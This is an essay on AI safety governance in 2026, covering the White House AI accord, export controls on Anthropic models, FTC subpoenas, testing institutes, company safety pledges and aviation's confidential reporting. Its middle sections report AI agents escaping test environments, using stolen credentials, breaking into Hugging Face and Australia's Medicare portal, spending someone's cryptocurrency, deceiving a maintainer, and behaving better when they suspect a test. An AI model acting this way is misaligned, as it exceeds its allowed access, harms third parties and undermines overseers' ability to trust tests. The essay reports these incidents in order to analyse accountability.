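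Trump then took questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour with the chief executives standing behind him. He compared the agreement to a constitution and called it "a form of protection." The midterm elections were five weeks away, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The timing suggests Trump wanted voters to see him taking action, but the hacking incidents warranted some response regardless of the election.

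Officials and executives gave other reasons. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the basic idea was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*). Confidence is an odd main goal for a safety agreement, since a company can produce it without making anything safer. But Zuckerberg also said that the companies would have ways to detect problems and that the Accord was only a start.

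David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. If voters see it that way, Trump gets credit for the agreement and the companies are blamed for a disaster.

### What outsiders can check

The Accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. In the table below, the first two columns give the commitments, and the other two give a judgement of how far anyone could verify them.

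| Commitment | Deadline | What outsiders could check | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company announces one | Whether it can delay a release |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if the company gives it | Which records the auditor may read |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | The roadmap | Whether engineers follow it |
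| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | The standards, if the company publishes them | Whether its models meet them |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the company reports a meeting | What the directors learned |

The dates are an improvement because they make it possible to show that a company is late, which nobody could have done in October. In January, any journalist can ask six companies who their auditor is.

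A company could meet every deadline by hiring people and writing documents. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies had four weeks from the meeting to hire an auditor, so a company that spends January negotiating access to its most sensitive test results will look worse than one that hires a lenient auditor by Christmas. The FDA's experience is a warning, because safety problems were more common among the drugs it approved just before a review deadline.

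The companies also have a lot of freedom over what the auditors examine. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the Accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The commitment to hold the board meeting is weaker still, because the companies only "will aim to" hold it, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

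The promise to have internal safety teams changes little for several of the companies, which already had them. The promised audits could matter more, since even Illinois doesn't require them until 2028.

Responsibility within the government has become somewhat clearer. In September, Trump was only considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force formally adopted a charter in October. Its chair is Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, whom Congress can question if the companies miss their deadlines.

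### The June order and the withdrawn models

Nearly four months before the Accord, the same administration took stronger action with much less ceremony. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House prepared an executive order in response and invited leading AI executives to watch the president sign it in late May, then abruptly postponed the event.

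Trump signed the order on 2 June in private, without the usual livestream. It created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Next Web reports that the earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, although Lennett calls the two versions nearly identical.

The official reasons for the order were to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the US ahead in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order was about the government's own computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order directs agencies to harden federal infrastructure against attacks that use AI. Lawfare describes similar measures in the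 leaked draft, including binding security directives for civilian agencies and more hiring of cybersecurity staff.

An order full of useful but dull security work got no ceremony, while a one-page voluntary pact got half an hour of television. This is hard to explain with a simple theory of credit claiming. One explanation is that Trump had promised not to regulate AI, so publicity for the order could have lost him support. The Next Web describes weeks of conflict inside the White House over how far to go. A second invitation may also have been embarrassing after the cancelled event in May.

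Ten days later the administration went much further. In a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, it told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

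Other interventions followed, and the public learned about them in different ways.

| Date (2026) | What the government did | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Ordered a voluntary early-access framework | The White House published the order |
| 12 June | Imposed export controls on two Anthropic models | The models disappeared |
| 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI disclosed the request |
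| 8 July | Cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | Axios reported it |
| Early August | Finished the early-access framework | Journalists reported it, but the text stayed private |

The stated reason for the export controls was national security. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, calls the controls unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Some critics suspect a grudge, because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since early in the year. But even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is hostile to Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The request to OpenAI also suggests that the concern went beyond Anthropic, although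 OpenAI got much gentler treatment.

It is unclear how much the withdrawal improved safety. Cody argues that similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. If so, some determined attackers could have switched to another model. The additional safeguards may have been the more valuable result, but few users would have noticed them.

Patients rarely learn of a drug that a regulator has blocked, but Anthropic's customers noticed the withdrawal of Fable 5 because they had been using it that week. Froman opens *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* by remarking that he had to write his newsletter without the world's most powerful model. Complaints like his may help explain why the controls lasted only 19 days. OpenAI's general customers had never had access to GPT-5.6, so they had less to miss in the 12 days before officials cleared it.

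### Who is responsible for a request?

The June order expressly ruled out using it to create a licensing system. In an analysis for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the government built one anyway, because any company that receives a request now knows what happened to Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the public couldn't tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

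Suppose a company shows a model to officials, they raise no objection, and someone later uses it to help shut down a hospital network. Under a formal licence, investigators could look up the standard the model had to meet, the evidence officials saw and who signed the approval. Under an informal system, officials could say that the company volunteered a preview and decided for itself to release the model. The company could reply that the government had tested the model and allowed the release.

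Dividing blame between an official and a company can make both careless. Suppose a new model has a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful review by either of them would halve it. The review is 1 unit of trouble for whoever does it, and taking all the blame for a disaster would be 100. A review is then worth 2 units to someone who expects all the blame, and proportionately less to someone who expects part of it. An official whose name is on a licence might expect 80% of the blame, so the review is worth 1.6 units and the official does it. If the official and the company each expect 40%, the review is worth only 0.8 units to each, so neither does it and the risk stays at 4%.

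These numbers are invented, and blame doesn't have to add up to 100%. The public could hold both sides fully responsible, which would give each a good reason to be careful. The government may also have made itself easier to blame, because it once forced two models off the market and can hardly claim after a disaster that it had no power to act.

An official who privately asks a company to delay a release depends on the company to keep the request quiet. But when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the "bad news" and said the government had requested the limit.

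Officials may have used informal methods because they had no better option, since Congress hadn't passed a law for this situation. Nothing in the public record shows that they did so to escape blame. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blames a lack of preparation. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that the government had not hired the experts it needed and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approvals.

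Improvisation is a good explanation for what happened in June, when officials had to act quickly, but less so for the secrecy in November. Some of that secrecy could be justified, because a detailed list of dangerous hacking tests might help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. But the government could publish which official decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can appeal without revealing the tests. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would make it much easier to assign responsibility, which may be one reason an administration wouldn't ask for it.

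### The FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used its existing formal powers. The agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

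The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. After the 2023 White House commitments, Tech Policy Press argued that this power could make voluntary promises more useful, because the companies' safety testing would generate records that the agency could use as evidence. The same argument applies to the Accord. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor monitors its models, but the auditor has seen almost nothing, the FTC might be able to call the claim deceptive. So a pledge with no penalty of its own can still create some legal risk, and the risk is greater when the pledge is precise than when it is vague.

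That could encourage companies to promise less. A lawyer who has read about the subpoenas may well advise a client to say that it "takes safety seriously" and leave out the number of tests.

A subpoena also lets an agency respond visibly to a scandal months before officials know whether anyone broke the law. The FTC's stated concern is consumer protection, and the breadth of its demands is evidence against the suspicion that it was targeting only Anthropic. The documents could be valuable even if the agency never brings a case, as long as its staff can understand them.

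### Government testing institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) relies on companies to volunteer their models for testing before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have done so since 2024 and that many other leading developers have since joined them. It argues that the government can get what it needs this way without coercion.

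The State of Brand reports that CAISI has done more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. This total measures activity, like the number of guns that airport screeners find. An assessment reduces risk only if it changes something, and a single one that led a company to fix a serious flaw might be worth the agency's whole budget.

The public seldom learns which kind of assessment took place. Suppose testers find that a model will help plan an attack on a water system, and the company fixes the flaw before launch. The company would rather not publicize it, and the testers need the company's goodwill to get access to the next model. Customers then see a safe model and have no reason to credit anyone but the company.

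Testers also have reason to be tactful because access is voluntary, and a company that dislikes a report could stop cooperating. The threat of export controls now makes refusing a test look riskier. The government's coercion may therefore have strengthened this quiet testing, even though critics have good reasons to dislike how it was done.

Safety staff at the companies these institutes test can tell a shallow test from a good one, much as the postal unions could tell which members of Congress were helping them. But the staff also have an interest in a favorable result, so their praise can't be the only measure of an institute's work.

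### The UK institute's own incident

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had to decide how to respond to a failure in one of its own tests. It was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model went beyond the test environment, attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In October it published an account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

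Along with an apology, the account reports that the institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Other testers therefore need to block a model's access to real systems and shouldn't rely on telling it what is real. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the apparent improvement may come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

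By publishing, the institute admitted that its own test had let out some of the dangerous behaviour it is supposed to find, and it gave an example to anyone who thinks governments shouldn't run such tests. But it also gave developers and other governments a reason to believe its reports when the news is bad. Finding out whether those developers and officials trust it more as a result would require a survey.

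The institute may have had little choice about disclosing the incident, so its decision may be only weak evidence against the theory that officials hide near misses. Anthropic knew about the incident, and the attack had reached somebody outside. Suppose an agency loses 10 units of reputation by admitting a failure and 50 if it is caught hiding one. Hiding the failure is then the better choice only when the chance of exposure is below 20%, and in this case the chance was probably higher. A harder test would be a failure that stayed inside the institute and that only its staff knew about, where the chance of exposure might be 5%.

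## How do credit and blame affect what AI companies do about safety?

AI companies face that harder test all the time, because most of what goes wrong with a model happens on the company's own computers, where only its staff can see it. They also choose how much to tell outsiders about their precautions.

### Promises to the White House

The voluntary commitments of 2023 allow a rough comparison of visible and hidden safety work, because every company made essentially the same eight promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well 16 companies had kept them. (Apple, the last of the 16, signed in 2024.)

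The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The mean score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The last column in the table below is an added judgement of how easily outsiders can see the work.

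| Commitment | Mean score | Can outsiders see the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Easily |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% | Easily |
| Research the risks to society | 55% | Partly |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% | Hardly |
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 35% | Hardly |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Easily |
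| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Easily |
| Secure model weights | 17% | Hardly |

The 17% mean for securing model weights follows the paper's text, which counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. The paper's detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which would raise the mean to 23%.

Companies scored an average of 56% on the four commitments that outsiders can easily check and 35% on the three that outsiders can hardly check. This fits the theory that companies favour visible measures, but most of the gap comes from the commitment to mark AI content. Fourteen companies got full marks for it, many of them because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Without that commitment, the gap falls from 21 points to 9, which is too small to mean much with so few commitments to compare.

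Comparisons within a single commitment are more informative. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing safety information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing it with the government. All 16 had published what their models could do, but only five had published safety evaluations. Both kinds of document are public, so visibility can't explain why fewer companies published safety evaluations. A list of a model's abilities helps the company sell it, whereas a safety evaluation may reveal a fault that people later blame the company for ignoring.

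Fear of blame might also explain why eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since such a scheme is easy to advertise but invites bad news. However, a theory that attributes high scores to seeking credit and low scores to avoiding blame can explain almost any result. The type of business is a simpler explanation for much of the variation. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Early signatories also scored higher than later ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the promises were closer to what those companies already did.

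### Secret security and no security

A company that keeps its security measures secret gets the same score as a company that has none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments.

Suppose half of all companies protect their weights well, 40% of those publish enough to earn a point, and the other companies publish nothing. A company that scores zero then still has a 38% chance of having good security. If only 10% of the well-protected companies publish enough, the chance is 47%, so a zero is almost no evidence of poor security, since the chance was 50% before seeing the score.

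Zeros are more informative for rewards to outsiders who find flaws. These rewards only work if outsiders know about them, so a company that hasn't published a scheme probably doesn't have one. The study's best evidence of neglect therefore concerns a measure that would have been easy to see if companies had adopted it.

Some companies scored zero on weight security for more ordinary reasons. The White House asked companies to guard model weights even if they hardly developed models of their own, and Meta, which also scored zero, gives away the weights of its main models.

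High scores can mislead too. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Companies also scored themselves generously. Salesforce claimed a point for its program that rewards people who find flaws, but Wang and colleagues withheld it because the company did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

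Even an accurate score would not show whether a company would have acted the same way without its promise. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a promise, on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

Other attempts to score AI companies, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, have faced the same lack of information about what happens inside them. Later reporting schemes ask for more information but still rely on companies to describe themselves. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, for example, OpenAI reports that it "continually invests in detecting misuse" and tests models before release. These statements describe the kinds of work OpenAI does but not how well it does that work.

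Published safety frameworks are more useful because they commit a company to stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of danger. Outsiders can see what the company should be doing if they trust its account of how dangerous the model is. When Anthropic published the first version of its framework in 2023, it reassured customers that the policy would not "alter current uses of Claude". That may only mean no model was yet dangerous enough to need more precautions.

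### Which safety research companies publish

Credit and blame may also influence which dangers companies study. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They considered three reasons a company might have for doing each kind of research: to improve its reputation, to prepare for regulation, or to make its products more useful. The table summarizes the incentives they describe for some of the research areas.

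| Research area | Papers | Likely incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Training models with human feedback | 31 | Makes products more helpful |
| Understanding how models work inside | 19 | Impresses technical recruits more than customers |
| Coping with unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Prevents embarrassing failures and opens new markets |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Lets a company claim that its model is safe |
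| Building misaligned models in order to study them | 1 | Could alarm the public, invite regulation and create liability |
| Dangers from AI systems interacting | 0 | Nobody could easily tell which company to blame |

A wish for public credit alone doesn't explain the pattern. Usefulness better explains why human feedback is the largest area, since it turned models that only continued text into helpful assistants. Research on how models work inside came second, though few customers notice it. Engineers deciding where to work do notice it, so companies may do it partly to impress a small expert audience. The preferences of particular companies also matter, since Anthropic produced most of the papers in that area.

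Fear of blame fits the bottom of the table better. A company that deliberately trains a model to deceive people, and finds that the usual safety training doesn't fix it, has made an important discovery. But it could be used against the company in court, just as an engineer's written warning could. Delaney and colleagues suggest that governments, universities and charities should expect to fund this kind of work themselves.

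Their explanations are informed guesses, because they didn't ask companies why they chose their projects. Companies keep some research private for good reasons, such as to avoid showing attackers how to beat a defence. The search also missed some DeepMind research on how AI systems interact. The prediction about unwelcome findings looks less accurate now, because OpenAI has since published a good deal about misbehaviour by its own models.

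### Safety as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that some technologies that companies present as protecting the public also help those companies avoid existing laws or discourage new ones.

Yew and Judge give end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message, as an example of avoidance. Meta presented it as a matter of safety, security and privacy. Because Meta can't read the messages, it also avoids much of the cost of dealing with demands for them from police and regulators. In another example, Google and Mastercard combined encrypted records in 2018 to find out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Google said the encryption stopped each company from seeing personally identifiable information about the other's users. Yew and Judge object that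 Google still learned more about how to influence consumers.

Companies have discouraged new laws partly by arguing that the science of AI safety testing is too young. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that this science was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. In a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the same immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a contradiction, because companies also describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety frameworks.

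The two positions are easier to reconcile than Yew and Judge suggest. A company can correct a bad test in its own framework within weeks, while a legislature may take years to correct one in a law. That is a good argument for letting a regulator update the tests, but a much weaker one for having no law. In his letter, Amodei also recognised benefits in governments pushing companies to develop the science.

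Yew and Judge don't claim that privacy technologies fail to protect people. Encryption keeps strangers from reading your messages whether or not it also reduces Meta's legal costs. Their argument matters most when a company offers a technology as a substitute for a law. Google did something close to this in 2021, when it asked the EU to prioritize privacy technologies and warned that they would make it hard to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements". Legislators could have responded by asking for a different kind of proof of compliance.

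### OpenAI's published failures

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

Two months later, outside researchers exposed another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the incident and promised rules for reporting such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It published the rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. It was also introducing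 a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make a payment. Its written reasoning included the question of whether this was allowed, followed by the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned".

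In another case, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader, an AI model that marks other models' work, accepted some of the resulting answers as correct. That is arguably more worrying than the download, because a model that gets good marks for breaking in may learn to do it again. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such activity. These changes could prevent many more incidents than the reports, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

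The order of events suggests that fear of blame pushed OpenAI towards disclosure. Once outsiders had reconstructed the wiki incident from old edits, the company had to assume that they might find others. But that fear can't explain everything OpenAI published, because outsiders would probably never have discovered some of the cases. OpenAI found many of them only by going back through old records, which a company that cared only about avoiding blame could have chosen not to do.

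The number 19 is also a poor guide to how safe OpenAI is compared with its competitors. Suppose one company has 20 incidents and publishes 19 of them, while another has 60 and publishes 3. The first company will seem about six times as dangerous, although it had a third as many incidents. If journalists and customers rank companies by published failures, they will reward the company that checks for them least carefully.

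### The late notice to Australia

OpenAI was much slower to tell one of its victims. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It retrieved public and non-public data, though Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said no personal information appeared to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

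Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to a record in OpenAI's security team | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's notice to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the notice to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

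Ignorance can explain only the first stage, which may have been shorter than 54 days because OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August at the latest. The company had been reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so some delay in finding one break-in is understandable. The next four weeks are harder to excuse because, although OpenAI may have needed time to work out what the agent had done, it could have sent a short warning first. It sent the notice less than a week after admitting the wiki incident, so public pressure may have made it act sooner.

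OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff there didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The email described a "security vulnerability" and said that an OpenAI model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. It also said that the model had read program files and created a test file on the server. A careful reader would have understood that this was an intrusion, but the wording drew attention to a flaw in the agency's website rather than to what OpenAI's agent had done.

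The company's security staff may simply have followed their normal procedure for reporting flaws in other people's software. But OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* also allows them, in some circumstances, to inform national cybersecurity bodies, which might have got a faster response.

Australian officials worried about blame too. The documents show government staff wondering whether OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late notice (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The government has since set up a taskforce, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

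If other AI companies think Albanese was angry mainly about the delay, they have a good reason to report the next breach quickly. If they think he would have been just as angry about a breach reported on the first day, they have more reason to hope that nobody finds out.

### The three dismissals

How a company treats staff who know about its failures also affects what outsiders learn about those failures. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

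OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it has not described the violations in detail.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

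Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone doing valuable safety work can still break a reasonable rule about confidential information. A company that lets outside investigators in also needs rules about what staff may show them. But OpenAI is asking the public to trust the result of an investigation the public can't see, and the people investigated had been talking to its outside investigator. If OpenAI is telling the truth, an independent person who could read the evidence and publish a conclusion would help both sides.

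Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's policy encourages employees to raise such concerns and prohibits retaliation against them, but employees now have to guess where raising a concern ends and mishandling information begins. Their safest course is to tell METR as little as possible. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

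OpenAI kept publishing after the dismissals, and four of its 19 cases appeared the following week. But those reports came through an official process, and managers control what goes into it.

### Accepting a cost and calling for law

Some companies have given up valuable capabilities for safety. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from its new model's training to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of the test it failed.

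Customers who want a model to find weaknesses in their own systems may prefer a competitor's, so this was a sacrifice. It also matters more for Moonshot than it would for OpenAI, because Moonshot released the weights in November. Anyone with the weights can strip out safeguards added afterwards, and the company can't recall the model. It is harder to add knowledge the model never had, though a determined attacker could train it on the missing material.

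Moonshot's decision is good evidence against the view that companies accept only safety measures that require little sacrifice. It is weaker evidence that they will do safety work without credit, because Moonshot announced the cut and could therefore get credit for it. The risk reduction may also have been modest, since the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over the previous model's score of 33%.

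Calling for regulation is a much smaller sacrifice than this, at least until a law passes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for binding rules on frontier developers, including a government power to block risky training. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning an industry steering regulation to serve its own interests.

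The accusation is plausible. Established companies already have safety teams and lawyers, so a costly rule can hurt a new competitor more than it hurts them. Slower AI development also benefits whichever company is ahead. Amodei argued against prescriptive rules in 2024, when Anthropic was a much smaller company. He may have changed his mind because the models became more dangerous, or because Anthropic now has a lead to protect. Both happened over the same two years, so the timing can't show which persuaded him.

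There are also good reasons to doubt it. Rules that apply only to frontier developers exempt most small competitors, and a power to block training could stop Anthropic's own next model. The company knows how much such powers can harm it, since the government forced it to withdraw two models in June. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which suggests that competitors don't regard one as a trick to help Anthropic. Sceptics could answer that these rivals also have a lead to protect.

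Sacks isn't a neutral judge either. He had praised the voluntary White House Accord as an achievement of Trump's leadership, and a call for binding rules implies that the Accord isn't enough.

The provisions Anthropic's lobbyists support in a bill would be better evidence of the company's motives than anything either man has said. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture will look right if they ask for exemptions that fit Anthropic's own models, and will be hard to sustain if they support clauses that would delay its next release more than its competitors'.

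## How have other fields rewarded safety that nobody sees?

Aviation, nuclear power and flood protection all depend on work the public can't see. Each field rewards that work without waiting for voters or customers to notice it. The four arrangements below have lasted for decades.

| Arrangement | Who observes the hidden work | Who pays | What stays private | What people gain by doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
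| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | NASA's analysts | The aviation regulator and NASA | The names of people who report | Protection from some penalties |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (US) | Inspectors, including staff from other plants | Nuclear companies | Each plant's grade | Standing among chief executives, and access to insurance |
| Community Rating System (US) | A contractor that checks what towns have done | Flood insurance customers | Very little | Cheaper flood insurance for residents |
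| Flood protection standards (Netherlands) | Water authorities, which report to a minister | A national fund and local water taxes | Very little | Money to repair weak defences |

### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the details to other airlines.

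Linda Connell, who ran NASA's reporting system until 2018, says United had also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA "said it didn't know what to do with the information," she recalls in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. Pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Their union said the reports could not go to the FAA and suggested NASA. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, an account of the system's origins, explains that NASA had no power to punish anyone and wanted the reports for its research on human error. NASA therefore had its own reason to run the system well. The new system opened in April 1976.

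NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form, with their name and contact details on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. One of them may phone the reporter to clear up a detail.
3. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an anonymous alert to whoever can fix it.
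4. NASA returns the stamped strip, which is the reporter's proof of having filed.
5. Analysts remove everything that could identify the people involved, and NASA destroys the original.

Reporting a mistake protects a pilot from a fine or suspension, but not from a finding that they broke the rules. Suppose a pilot accidentally strays into restricted airspace and tells NASA, and the FAA then spots the mistake on radar. The FAA can't use the report as evidence, but it can still use the radar record to establish the violation.

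The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) lets a pilot who reports a violation escape the penalty only if the violation was accidental and did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it. In effect, a pilot can escape a penalty this way about once every five years, though they can report as often as they like.

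NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached, so the safe harbour covers near misses but not somebody who has caused a crash. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. NASA also bars its analysts from ongoing work for the FAA or the airlines, so nobody who reads a report answers to the reporter's boss.

Immunity explains only some of the reports, since Connell says about 42% have nothing to do with broken rules. Monthly reports have risen from about 400 in the early days to 8,841 in 2023, and the total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. These reports had led to more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The totals are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, because people choose whether to report, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about any statistics based on the reports.

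### What the reports changed, and what they didn't

NASA admits that the number of accidents the reporting system has prevented is "unknowable". The evidence that the system works is mostly specific changes that people can trace to reports.

Some aviation safety fixes are small. Pilots complained to NASA that mirrors at an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling them. NASA issued an alert, and the complaints fell after the plant repositioned its mirrors. In 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews might miss in bad weather. NASA also says it played a considerable part in the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans idle conversation during take-off, landing and other critical parts of a flight.

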